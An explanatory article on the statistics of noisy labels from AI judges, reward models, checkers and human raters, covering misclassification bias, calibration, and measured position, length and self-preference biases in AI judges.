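# Noisy AI and Human Labels as Measurements, and the Systematic Bias They Carry

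## Labels as measurements

Developers judge an AI system largely by its outputs. They collect labels to find out how many of its answers are correct, how many of its replies could hurt someone, or which of two drafts a reader would prefer. A label is a judgment attached to one item, such as "correct" for an answer or "unsafe" for a reply, and the labeller is the person, model or program that gives it. Developers then combine thousands of labels into a single number, which they report in a benchmark table or use to decide on a release or train the next model. Economists do much the same when they have a language model sort news headlines or congressional bills by topic and then run regressions on the result.

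Some of the labels are wrong, and how much that matters depends on the target quantity, which is what a researcher wants the labels to measure. *Large Language Models*, a guide for economists by Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2025), defines the target as the measurement a researcher would make with unlimited time and money, typically by having an expert read every text carefully. Few researchers can afford this for a whole dataset, but many can afford it for a small part. The resulting trusted labels, also called gold labels or a calibration set, are treated as correct and used as the reference for all the others. Ludwig and colleagues point out that without them, a researcher cannot tell how large the errors in the cheaper labels are or what pattern they follow.

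### Three quantities

A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions, and its target quantity is the share of a model's answers that are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) defines this target exactly. Each answer has a true value, 1 if people would judge it correct and 0 if they would not, and the target is the expected value over the kind of questions being tested. A typical evaluation instead reports the share of answers that another AI model, the judge, marked correct. The trusted labels are human verdicts on a smaller set of answers that the judge has also graded.

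Developers also want to know the rate of harmful replies in deployment, meaning the share of all replies to real users that break the safety policy. OpenAI publishes a related figure called "not_unsafe", the share of ChatGPT's replies that its policies do not forbid. Language models do this grading, according to an addendum to OpenAI's GPT-5 documentation. But the figure is not a deployment rate. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026) warns that the company built the test around cases that its existing models did not yet handle well, so the error rates do not represent average traffic. Even a flawless grader could not recover the deployment rate from those conversations, because they are not a representative sample. This sampling problem is separate from wrong labels and needs its own correction.

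Training requires a quality score, a number for how good each answer is. This target is harder to define, since quality has no natural unit and raters asked for marks out of ten will use the scale differently. Developers mostly ask for comparisons instead. Lambert observes in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that people find it far easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. In a common format, a rater sees two answers and compares them on a five-point scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better". The preferred answer is only the one the rater judged better, and sometimes both are wrong.

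The same simple description fits most of these uses. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) give each output an expensive true score and a cheap proxy score, each either 0 or 1. The goal is to estimate the average true score. Their set-up covers question answering, safety tests and "arena" comparisons, in which two models answer the same prompt and one wins. It also covers cheap human labour, since a crowdworker standing in for an expert supplies a proxy score just as a language model does.

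### AI judges, reward models and automatic checkers

An AI judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade outputs. It may pick the better of two answers, score a single answer, or work through a list of criteria called a rubric. The judge replies in text, so a program has to extract the verdict and convert it to a number, such as 1 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", before anyone can average the results. This step can also fail. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, a 2026 audit of AI judges, checks whether each verdict could be parsed and what the program did when it could not, along with more familiar measures such as accuracy.

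A reward model turns comparisons into scores, and it belongs to a procedure called reinforcement learning from human feedback. A developer starts with a language model that can already follow instructions and has it write several answers to each of many prompts. Raters choose between the answers. The developer trains a second model, the reward model, on those choices, and then adjusts the first model, now called the policy, so that its answers earn higher scores. The link between choices and scores is usually the Bradley-Terry model of 1952, which *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, a lecture from Lambert's course, calls the backbone of reward modelling. If answers A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is

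$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

Equal scores give each answer a 50% chance of being preferred. A one-point lead raises the higher-scored answer's chance to 73%, and a two-point lead raises it to 88%. Training picks the scores that make the raters' recorded choices as likely as possible. The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing, and a score of 3 means nothing by itself. According to the lecture, the single number combines helpfulness, honesty, harmlessness and anything else that swayed the raters.

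When a program can test the answer to a task, developers often replace the reward model with an automatic checker, also called a verifier. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies, sorts checkers by how they work. Answer checkers extract the final answer and compare it with an answer key. Execution-based checkers run the output, for example by running a program against a set of tests. Model-based checkers are language models that compare the response with a reference, so the same model can be an AI judge in an evaluation and a checker in training. In each case the response gets a reward of 1 or 0, and a common training method then reinforces responses whose reward exceeds the average for other attempts at the same question.

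A checker can be wrong, though people easily take its output for the truth because it is a program. In Gupta and Joshi's example, a checker that compares strings of characters may accept one of "1/2" and "0.5" and reject the other, even though they are the same number.

### The four outcomes of a yes/no label

A yes/no label can be a correct yes, a correct no, a wrong yes or a wrong no. Suppose an AI judge grades 1,000 benchmark answers, 600 of which are actually correct. The counts below use the error rates of an example judge from Lee and colleagues, which wrongly rejects 10% of correct answers and wrongly accepts 30% of incorrect ones.

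| | Truly correct | Truly incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge marks "correct" | 540 (true positives) | 120 (false positives) | 660 |
| Judge marks "incorrect" | 60 (false negatives) | 280 (true negatives) | 340 |
| Total | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |

The base rate is the share of items that are truly positive, here 600 out of 1,000, or 60%. On a benchmark, the base rate is the target quantity. Sensitivity is the share of truly positive items that the labeller marks positive, here 540 out of 600, or 0.9. Specificity is the share of truly negative items that the labeller marks negative, here 280 out of 400, or 0.7. Which answer counts as "positive" is a convention. A safety team may treat either harmful or harmless replies as positive, and switching between them swaps sensitivity and specificity.

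Youden's J combines the two:

$$J = \text{sensitivity} + \text{specificity} - 1$$

*Youden's J Statistic* (Weisstein) records that W. J. Youden proposed J in 1950 for rating diagnostic tests, and that it runs from −1 to 1. The example judge has a J of 0.6 because it marks 90% of correct answers "correct" but also 30% of incorrect ones, a gap of 60 percentage points. A perfect labeller has a J of 1. A labeller with a J of 0 marks correct and incorrect answers "correct" equally often, so its labels carry no information. If J is below 0, the labeller marks incorrect answers "correct" more often than correct ones, and a user can make the labels useful by reversing every one.

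A judge can have high plain agreement but a low J. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that marks every answer "correct". On a benchmark where the model gets 90% of the questions right, this judge agrees with the truth 90% of the time, but its J is 0.

But J does not show whether a labeller leans towards accepting or rejecting answers. *Binary diagnostic tests*, a chapter of a biostatistics text, notes that a sensitivity of 0.9 with a specificity of 0.7 gives the same J as the reverse. Of the 1,000 answers above, 60% are correct, but the first judge reports 66%. A judge with the two rates swapped would accept 420 of the correct answers and 40 of the incorrect ones, and would report 46%. Interpreting a score therefore requires both rates.

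### Readings, not facts

A label depends on the judge as well as on the item being labeled, just as a temperature reading depends on the thermometer as well as on the patient. Yet most existing evaluation pipelines either treat an AI judge's outputs as ground truth or adjust them with rules of thumb, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) instead treats evaluation as a classical measurement-error problem, in which the trusted human label is the true value and the judge's label is a noisy stand-in for it.

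If a label is a measurement, a new instrument can change the score while the thing measured stays the same. OpenAI cautions in its August 2026 document that policies, graders and datasets evolve, and that readers should generally not compare its new safety scores with those in older documents. Treating labels as measurements also lets us adjust for an instrument's known bias. HealthBench Professional, a test of health answers for clinicians, awards points against a rubric, so long answers have more chances to earn them. OpenAI therefore deducts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000, which lowers the score of its GPT-5.6 Sol model from 56.6 to 54.0. The adjustment is rough, since some long answers deserve their points.

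A measurement can also be consistent but wrong, like a bathroom scale that always shows three kilos too many. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) applies this point to AI judges, using psychological testing's distinction between reliability (giving steady results) and validity (measuring what the test should measure). Its evidence raises doubts about human labels too. Models that used only the surface form of the answers reproduced between 55% and 67% of the labels in five public collections, including 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a well-known set of chatbot comparisons. A judge could therefore match many of those votes without assessing what the answers said.

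### One item or an average

People use labels to decide about single items, such as whether to block a reply or accept an answer, and to estimate averages over many items, such as a benchmark score or a rate of harm. A labeller can do one of these jobs well and the other badly.

Medicine offers a clear example, as doctors can often check a quick test against a better one. *Binary diagnostic tests* reports a study in which 421 patients in New Zealand general practices answered two spoken screening questions about depression and then took a fuller diagnostic interview. The two questions had a sensitivity of 97% and a specificity of 67%. They worked very well for ruling out depression in a single patient, since 263 of the 264 people who screened negative did not have it. But the share of patients they flagged, 37%, was a very poor estimate of how common depression was, because only 7% had it.

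A judge's errors can also cancel out. If the example judge labels 1,000 answers of which 750 are correct, it wrongly rejects 75 of those and wrongly accepts 75 of the other 250. The measured accuracy of the answers is then 75%, which is right even though 150 of the labels are wrong. With these error rates, the errors cancel only at this base rate, because the gap between the measured and the true share depends on the base rate as well as on the two error rates.

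Both jobs are harder when the event is rare. In the Million Women Study, a British study of women's health, mammograms had a sensitivity of 86.6% and a specificity of 96.8%, for a J of 0.83. But only 0.6% of the women had cancer, so just 14% of those with a positive mammogram had it. The mammograms flagged 3.7% of the women, about six times the share who had cancer. Harmful replies are presumably rare in ordinary use too. If so, a safety grader as accurate as these mammograms could flag mostly harmless replies and give a rate of harm several times too high.

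An overall error rate is of limited help when making a decision about one item, because some items are harder to judge than others. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) models how verdicts vary with the item, the judge and small changes in presentation to estimate how far to trust a panel of judges on a particular item. Training uses rewards both individually and in aggregate, since each score pushes the policy on one answer and the policy's eventual behaviour reflects the sum of many pushes.

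### Why anyone uses cheap labels

The most obvious reason is price. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-Training Methods*, estimates that a human preference label costs between $1 and $10 or more per prompt, while one from an AI model costs less than a cent. His book describes a contract of about $500,000 for human preference data as small.

Human labels are also slow to collect. Such a contract might deliver its data in weekly batches over six weeks, and the buyer should expect to throw away a good part of the early batches. The delay matters because preference data works best when it concerns answers from the current version of the model, and Lambert notes that data often goes stale if a team can't train on it right away. An AI judge can grade a new version's answers as soon as they exist.

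AI graders also do work that hardly anyone would pay people to do at the same scale. For its August 2026 models, OpenAI had an AI grader with web access look for factual errors in answers to three sets of difficult prompts, including medical, legal and financial questions. A human team would have had to look up the claims one by one for every model in the comparison. The company reports the share of claims with an error and the share of answers with at least one. Measured this way, GPT-5.6 Sol's factual error rates were roughly 60% lower than its predecessor's. Because the 60% compares two sets of the grader's readings, it equals the true improvement only if the grader's mistakes do not distort the comparison.

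Lambert reports a rule of thumb from early debates about replacing human raters, that human preference data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI-generated preference data is low-noise, high-bias. He presents this as folklore, not as a finding, and human raters also have well-documented biases. If the rule is even roughly right, AI labels save less than their lower price suggests for anyone estimating an average, because buying more labels reduces noise but not bias.

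## Random error, systematic error and bias

Random mistakes in yes/no labels usually do not average out, so they can do lasting harm even though collecting more labels reduces noise.

An error is random if its probability depends only on the item's true value. For example, a judge makes random errors if it rejects one correct answer in ten, whatever the answer looks like. An error is systematic if its probability depends on some other feature of the item, such as its length or format. Bias is a property of an estimate rather than a label, and is the gap between the estimate's expected value and the truth. The expected value is the average estimate over many repetitions of the whole exercise.

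Other fields define these terms differently. *Scientific Committee guidance on appraising and integrating evidence from epidemiological studies*, from the European Union's food safety agency (EFSA), equates systematic error with bias and describes it as error that would remain even in an infinitely large study. The JCGM, the international committee responsible for the standard vocabulary of measurement, defines random error as the part that varies unpredictably when someone repeats a measurement. Its average over many repetitions is "generally assumed to be zero".

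That assumption suits a thermometer, which can read too high or too low. An error in a yes/no label can go only one way for a given answer, too low if the answer is correct (1) and too high if it is incorrect (0). The example judge from the previous section (sensitivity 0.9, specificity 0.7) has an average error of −0.1 on correct answers and +0.3 on incorrect ones, which is why its errors cancelled only when 75% of the answers were correct.

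### From the true rate to the measured rate

Call the true rate θ. A share θ of the items is truly positive, and the labeller marks a fraction of them, its sensitivity, as positive. The remaining share, 1 − θ, is truly negative, and the labeller wrongly marks a fraction of those, one minus its specificity, as positive too. Adding the two groups gives the misclassification formula:

$$\text{measured rate} = \text{sensitivity} \times \theta + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - \theta)$$

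For the example judge, the formula gives these results:

| True rate | Correct answers accepted | Incorrect answers accepted | Measured rate | Bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 15% | 60% | +10 points |
| 75% | 67.5% | 7.5% | 75% | 0 |
| 90% | 81% | 3% | 84% | −6 points |

Two of the three scores in this table are biased, even though every error behind them is random in the sense defined above. The bias arises because this judge's measured rate, after collecting the terms in θ, equals 0.3 + 0.6θ, where 0.6 is Youden's J. As the true rate rises from 0% to 100%, the measured rate rises only from 30% to 90%. A judge overestimates true rates below a crossing point and underestimates those above it. Lee and colleagues give this point as (1 − specificity) divided by the sum of the two error rates, which here is 0.3/0.4, or 75%. Anyone who knows both error rates can also solve the formula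 for the measured rate to find the true rate, which is the basis of a standard correction.

Collecting more labels narrows the confidence interval around a biased estimate without removing the bias. Suppose the true rate is 50%, but a judge's grades on 10,000 answers give a rate of 60%. The standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4 / 10,000), or about 0.005, so the 95% confidence interval extends about one percentage point on each side of 60%, while the true rate is ten points away. With only 100 answers, the interval would run from about 50.4% to 69.6% and nearly include the true rate.

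Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, found this failure in practice. They compared a cheap AI judge with a stronger model, GPT-5, on answers to 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. They treated GPT-5's scores as the truth. In 50 repetitions of the analysis, the usual 95% intervals around the cheap judge's raw averages never contained the GPT-5 reference value.

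### Rare events

Suppose 1% of a chatbot's replies are harmful, and a safety grader has a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.98. Of 10,000 replies, 100 are harmful and the grader catches 90. It also flags 2% of the 9,900 harmless replies, which is 198. The measured rate is 2.9%, almost three times the true rate, and more than two-thirds of the flags are false.

Catching every harmful reply would make this estimate slightly worse, because the ten extra detections would raise the measured rate to 3.0%. Raising the specificity to 0.99 would lower the measured rate to 1.9%. False positives also make improvements look smaller. If the developer halved the true rate to 0.5%, the measured rate would fall only from 2.9% to 2.4%, a drop of about 15%.

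Pinterest has to deal with this problem daily. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe a system that estimates what share of users' views go to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels a fresh sample each day. For a labeller with sensitivity r and false positive rate f (one minus specificity), they write the bias as a fraction of the true rate:

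$$\text{relative bias} \approx \frac{f}{\theta} - (1 - r + f)$$

As θ gets smaller, the first term grows without limit, while the loss from missed violations stays bounded. If 0.1% of views go to violating content, a false positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of the measured violations false. With a sensitivity of 0.9, the estimate is then 90% too high. With a sensitivity of 0.5, it would still be about 50% too high. These numbers come from the formula, since Pinterest keeps its actual rates confidential.

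The company therefore tunes its prompts to minimise false positives while keeping sensitivity above a set minimum. It also treats a sudden rise in the measured rate as suspect, so staff rerun the labelling on the same content and send the positives that most influence the estimate to policy experts. Dobi and colleagues add that most false positives are borderline material, so an inflated figure may still track changes in what users experience, even though it overstates how often content breaks the written policy.

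### Errors that depend on the item

Real labellers' sensitivity usually varies with what they grade. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (Ameur, Bouzefrane and Banerjee, 2026) cites an earlier analysis of three AI judges that graded web agents, which are models that carry out tasks in a browser. The judges recognised between 84% and 88% of the successes on the shortest third of the agents' action records, but only between 18% and 48% on the longest third. Long tasks may differ in other ways, so the comparison does not prove that length caused the drop, but the pattern matters to anyone using the scores, whatever its cause.

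One of the three judges had a sensitivity of 0.88 on short records and 0.36 on long ones. It would therefore recognise 78% of an agent's successes if 80% of them were short, but 47% if only 20% were. The judge's error rate differs between agents even though its input doesn't identify them.

Systematic errors do not always bias an average. Suppose a judge grades 500 long answers and 500 short ones, and half of each are correct. It wrongly accepts 50 incorrect long answers and wrongly rejects 50 correct short ones, so it marks 50% of all the answers correct, which is the true rate. The errors cancel because the set has equal numbers of long and short answers. If a model wrote only long answers and half were correct, the same judge would give it 60%, and if it wrote only short ones, 40%.

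Running the same judge again is a poor remedy for systematic error. The JCGM defines systematic error as error that stays constant or varies predictably across repeated measurements, which includes a mistake the judge makes on every run. Ameur and colleagues show that a majority vote over repeated calls can increase the bias, because it pushes the judge's accuracy on each type of item further from one half. If a judge is right 40% of the time on some type of item, a majority of three independent calls is right only 35% of the time.

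*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) breaks down the variance on AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the consortium MLCommons. The choice of judge contributed the most, at 43.8%, and disagreement between judges over particular items added 16.7%. Noise between repeated runs was large for single items but contributed less than 0.5% to the variance of the average. An evaluation with only one judge would not show the effect of the choice of judge, because that judge's leniency or strictness affects all its labels and does not appear as variation.

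### Comparing two groups

Researchers often care less about a rate than about a difference, such as the gap between two models or between patients on two drugs. Epidemiologists call misclassification non-differential if the error rates are the same in both groups. For a yes/no outcome, this means that one sensitivity and one specificity apply to both. Subtracting one group's formula from the other's then removes the constant term and leaves

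$$\text{measured difference} = J \times \text{true difference}$$

The example judge measures true rates of 50% and 90% as 60% and 84%, so the 40-point gap shrinks to 24 points, 0.6 times its true size. The better group still has the higher measured rate as long as J is positive. *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* describes the same shrinkage towards zero in clinical trials that classify patients as having responded to treatment or not.

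The factor J applies to differences, not ratios. If a labeller gives no false positives and has the same sensitivity in both groups, it multiplies both groups' rates by that sensitivity, which leaves their ratio unchanged. Simulations in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19* support this for the odds ratio, which compares the odds of infection in vaccinated and unvaccinated people. With perfect specificity and equal sensitivity in the two groups, the estimated ratio was at most 3% too high in the typical run. With a specificity of 0.99, the typical error ranged from 8% to 38%, in part because sensitivity also differed between the groups in some of those runs.

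Misclassification is differential if sensitivity or specificity differs between the groups. The constant terms no longer cancel, so the measured gap can be too small, too large or reversed. Suppose two models both answer 50% of questions correctly, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for each. Its specificity is 0.7 for the first model, whose wrong answers sound plausible, and 0.9 for the second, whose wrong answers are easy to spot. The first model scores 60% and the second 50%. Multiplying the true difference of zero by a constant could not produce this ten-point gap.

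Crayton (2026), in *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, gives the general rule that the error in a measured difference between two groups equals the bias in one group minus the bias in the other. Crayton asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then followed up with prompts that applied different kinds of pressure. An automatic scorer marked whether each reply made an unsupported claim. In a balanced check of 288 replies, the scorer did well overall, with an F1 of 0.916. (F1 combines sensitivity with the share of positive labels that are correct, and its maximum is 1.) But its false positive rate ranged from 2.6% under one prompt to 33.3% under another.

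With only 48 replies per prompt, that spread could be due to chance. A larger check, on 300 matched cases, is more convincing. By the scorer's labels, expressing confidence in the model's knowledge raised unsupported claims by 9.3 percentage points compared with a neutral follow-up. By the labels of a separate language model, used as the reference, the increase was 2.3 points, too small to distinguish from zero. The scorer overstated the effect by 7 points relative to this reference, with a 95% interval from 1.3 to 12.8. A second reference model also gave 2.3 points, though Crayton had no human labels to confirm which estimate was right.

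Equal error rates are a demanding condition. *Benchmark Illusion* (2026) describes a hypothetical drug-safety study in which a language model reads patients' records for signs of an adverse event. To meet the condition, the model's error rate would have to be the same for patients on the new drug and on the comparator, and for short and long hospital stays. Different language models make different errors, so the estimated effect of the drug would depend partly on which model the researcher chose.

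### Calibrated scores and a changing population

Many labellers give a score between 0 and 1 instead of a yes or no. Scores are calibrated if they match observed frequencies, so that 70% of the items scored 0.7 are truly positive. *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction* (2025) points out that calibration is not the same as accuracy. On a benchmark where 60% of answers are correct, a judge that scored every answer 0.6 would be perfectly calibrated but could not tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

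Even that judge would get the average right. Suppose a calibrated judge scores 400 answers at 0.2 and 600 at 0.7. Then 80 of the first group and 420 of the second are correct, so half of the 1,000 answers are correct, and the average score is 0.5. This holds for any set of scores, because the scores in each group add up to the number of correct answers in it. The average score is therefore an unbiased estimate of the share correct on the population where the calibration holds.

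The average of a classifier's raw scores often differs from the true share of positives. In *Calibrate-Extrapolate*, Wu and Resnick (2024) simulated 20,000 items, 20% of them positive, and scored them with a strong and a weak classifier. Averaging the raw scores put the share of positives at 39.7% for the strong classifier and 35.4% for the weak one. They then obtained true labels for up to 2,000 items and used them to replace each score with the frequency of positives observed at that score. Averaging these frequencies gave 20.4% and 19.7%.

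Problems start when someone applies the converted scores to a new population, as the example judge can show. On the 1,000 answers in the previous section, 82% of those it marked "correct" were correct, as were 18% of those it marked "incorrect". Replacing the verdicts with scores of 0.82 and 0.18 makes the judge calibrated, and the average score is 60%, the true share of correct answers.

If the same judge grades a better model that gets 90% of its answers right, it marks 84% of them "correct". The converted scores average 72%, which is further from the truth than the raw 84%. The judge's sensitivity and specificity have not changed, but 96% of the answers it marks "correct" are now correct, up from 82%. The converted scores are still based on the earlier population, so they pull the estimate towards that population's accuracy.

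A score can also lose its calibration when the mix of items changes, because different kinds of item can receive the same score but differ in accuracy. Suppose short and long answers both receive 0.7, but 90% of the short answers are correct and only 50% of the long ones are. In an even mix, 70% are correct, so the score is calibrated. With nine long answers for every short one, only 54% are correct, but the score is still 0.7.

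A stronger classifier reduces the error. When Wu and Resnick raised the share of positives from 20% to 60% and kept the distribution of scores within each class the same, the calibrated estimate was 52.6% for the strong classifier and only 23.9% for the weak one. A method that assumes those distributions are stable came within a point of 60% for both. In another simulation, they instead fixed the frequency of positives at each score. That method then estimated 98% for a weak classifier when the truth was 33%, while the calibrated average was almost exact. Choosing between the methods therefore requires an assumption about whether the score distributions within each class or the frequency of positives at each score stayed the same.

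Researchers can test that assumption with trusted labels from the new population. Landesberg and Narayan calibrated their cheap judge on one language model's answers and then checked it on others. The calibration carried over to three similar systems but failed for one deliberately set up to be unhelpful, where the calibrated scores were too high by 0.31 on average.

### Squared bias plus variance

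Bias and noise can be put on a common scale through the mean squared error, the expected value of the squared distance between an estimate and the truth. An estimate misses the truth partly because it differs from its own long-run average and partly because that average is off. Squaring the sum of the two parts produces a cross term, but it averages to zero, which leaves

$$\text{mean squared error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

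At a true rate of 50%, the example judge has a bias of 0.1, so the squared bias is 0.01. With 100 labels the variance is 0.0024, which gives a mean squared error of 0.0124. With 10,000 labels the variance almost disappears, but the mean squared error is still just over 0.01, so a hundred times as many labels reduce it by less than a fifth. Dobi and colleagues at Pinterest advise teams to improve the prompt and add targeted human checks when the quality of the labeller's decisions is the limiting factor, because a bigger sample alone will not help.

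The formula can also be used to compare a biased judge with a sample of trusted labels. A random sample of 25 trusted labels has no bias and, at a true rate of 50%, a variance of 0.25/25, or 0.01. By this measure, an unlimited supply of labels from the example judge is only as accurate as those 25 trusted labels. If the judge's bias were one percentage point, its labels would be as accurate as 2,500 trusted ones and could cost far less.

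A biased labeller can therefore be more accurate than an unbiased one when labels are few. *From Fallback to Frontline* (Amin, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 120 online comments. The target was the share of a group, such as women, who would find each comment toxic, and the reference was the average answer of at least 50 members of that group. One member's own yes or no is an unbiased but very noisy estimate of that share. A single estimate from a language model was about as accurate as the average of three to five members' answers. The model was also less biased than people who guessed how the group would answer, which does not fit the common belief that human labels are noisy but unbiased. Asking the same model repeatedly helped little because its estimates hardly varied. Averaging more members' own answers keeps reducing the variance, so a large enough sample of them will be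 more accurate than any biased model.

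## Biases found in AI judges and human raters

Only experiments can show how biased a particular labeller is. Researchers usually change something that should not affect the verdict, such as the order of two answers, and count how often the verdict changes. Some flaws found in the AI judges of 2023 have nearly disappeared from the best models, while others remain large. Most of the newer judges discussed here came out between late 2025 and mid-2026.

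### Position

A judge has position bias if it tends to prefer an answer because of where the answer appears in the prompt. The test is to ask for a verdict, swap the two answers and ask again. A judge that picks whichever answer comes first will choose a different winner after the swap, instead of picking the same answer both times.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) ran an early version of this test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*. They had GPT-3.5 answer each question twice, which produced pairs of very similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders for 65% of the pairs, GPT-3.5 for 46% and Claude-v1 for 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer. The test was hard, since even people could not always tell the answers apart.

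Newer judges vary widely in position bias. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, repeated the swap with 21 judges on MT-Bench and measured how far the first answer's share of wins was from 50%. The gap was 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.4 for Claude Opus 4.6, 8.3 for GPT-5.4 and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B, a small model. They switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, which may have increased the bias. *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports almost no position bias in models that reason before answering, though its tasks were multiple-choice and multi-document questions, not judging.

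The size and even the direction of the bias depend on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 had a gap of only 4.1 points on MT-Bench. But when it compared summaries for *BayesJudge* (2026), its verdict changed with the order in 908 pairs. In 794 of these it chose whichever summary came second, and in only one did it choose whichever came first. GPT-4o-mini also favoured the second summary, but in *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) it favoured the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. A team therefore needs to run the swap test on its own material. Testing with two identical answers is not enough, because in *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) judges called every identical pair a tie, but the order affected their verdicts when one answer displayed citations.

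Some reversals come from noise. If a judge independently picks answer A with probability $p$ in each order, its two verdicts disagree with probability $2p(1-p)$, which is never above 50%. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) found reversals in 55.4% of pairs across four families of open models from 2024, so this kind of noise cannot explain them all. The judges picked the first answer 78% of the time.

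A common remedy for position bias is to have the judge compare the two answers in both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdict changes. This cancels the advantage of coming first, but it also discards any real preference the judge had between those answers. With the judges that Awuni and colleagues tested, more than half of the pairs would become ties.

### Length

Zheng and colleagues tested whether AI judges reward length itself by making answers longer without adding information. They took 23 answers that contained a numbered list, had GPT-4 rephrase the list, and put the rephrased copy in front of the original. Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 each preferred the longer version 91% of the time, and GPT-4 did so 9% of the time.

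Norman and colleagues tested their 21 judges for the same bias by correlating each verdict with the difference in length between the two answers. The correlation was practically zero (below 0.011) for every judge. But this method does not hold the quality of the answers constant. If the longer answers also contained more mistakes, a judge could reward the length and penalise the mistakes, and the two effects would cancel. Norman and colleagues also warn that the result comes from a single set of grading instructions.

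*Judging the Judges* (2026) describes a test closer to the first one, in which each of 50 answers was given a longer version with more detail and elaboration but no new facts. Three of the four judges preferred the longer versions, with scores between +0.24 and +0.44 on a scale where zero means no preference. The fourth, a Claude model, leaned slightly the other way, at −0.12. All four usually recognised when a shortened answer had lost something useful, so they were not judging by length alone. Plain repetition may sway few judges now, but some still favour elaboration that adds no facts.

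When an AI judge prefers a wordier answer, whether it has made an error depends on whether readers would value the elaboration, and only people can settle that. For *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026), six graduate students compared 250 answers with versions that a language model had rewritten to be wordier. Three students rated each pair on a five-point scale from "much worse" to "much better". Such ratings make it possible to distinguish a bias towards length from a reasonable preference for a fuller answer.

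### Self-preference

Self-preference is harder to test, because a judge that prefers its own answers may be right. Zheng and colleagues compared each judge's verdicts with those of people. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude-v1 gave itself one 25 points higher. But both judges also favoured some other models, GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the data were limited, so Zheng and colleagues concluded that they could not tell whether the bias existed.

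Later studies counted the cases in which a judge voted for its own answer even though it was the worse one. But a judge that got a question wrong may vote this way because the question is too hard for it to recognise anyone's right answer. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, therefore replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They count as self-preference only the votes for the judge's own wrong answer in excess of those for the other model's.

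About half of the results from four earlier studies lost statistical significance when the studies were rerun with this control. On a reading test, Llama-3.1-8B gave its own wrong answers an average vote of 33.5%, but gave other models' wrong answers 7.6 points more. Some of the bias remained. On a set of open-ended questions, Qwen2.5-32B's apparent self-preference fell from 22.3% to 11.9 points. Most of these models are from 2025 or earlier.

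Awuni and colleagues tested a related bias, a preference for answers from models of the same family, by holding the answers fixed and changing the judge. Qwen's answers received 62.0% support from the Qwen judge and an average of 54.4% from the other three judges, a lift of 7.6 points. All four families had such a lift, from 3.4 to 8.4 points. Comparing the Qwen judge's support for Qwen with its support for the other families overstates the bias, at 16 points, because Qwen's answers were also the strongest. The same comparison makes the Yi judge appear unbiased, even though its lift was as large as Qwen's, because Yi's answers were weaker.

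Familiarity may partly explain the same-family effect. The judges could predict text from their own family more easily, and adding this predictability to the statistical model reduced the effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues do not treat this as proof that familiarity causes the effect.

Another approach is to compare only answers of equal quality. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) had two strong models score answers from 20 other models on a ten-point scale. They paired answers whose average scores were within 0.25 points of each other, then measured how much more often a judge chose its own answer than predicted by a baseline that excluded its answers. More capable models were not reliably fairer, and some were more biased. However, the two scoring models differed by 0.54 points on a typical answer, about twice the gap allowed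 within a pair, so some of the paired answers probably were not equal in quality.

Tests of stronger models from 2026 found small effects or none. *Section 4b*, an online summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.6 raised their ratings by less than 0.2 points out of 10 when told that Claude had written a transcript. The effect was larger in Claude Haiku 4.5. This test measures how models respond to a stated author, so it could miss a preference for a familiar style. *The Quiet Bundling* reports that coding agents built on Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 did not rate code higher when it came from their own company.

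Judges still show some self-preference. In *CAREBench* (2026), a child-safety benchmark that included Opus 4.6, judges were modestly less likely to call a reply unacceptable if it came from their own family, even after adjusting for how strict each judge was and how often each model failed. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Gemma-4B overrated itself by nearly 11 points on the health benchmark HealthBench, but it found no strong self-preference in Llama models. The bias was smaller on criteria that were easier to verify, such as whether an answer followed instructions.

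### Severity

Severity is how harshly a judge marks. It matters little when one judge compares two answers, because the judge applies the same standard to both, but it affects absolute scores and pass rates. Researchers measure it by having many judges mark the same work and comparing each judge's average mark.

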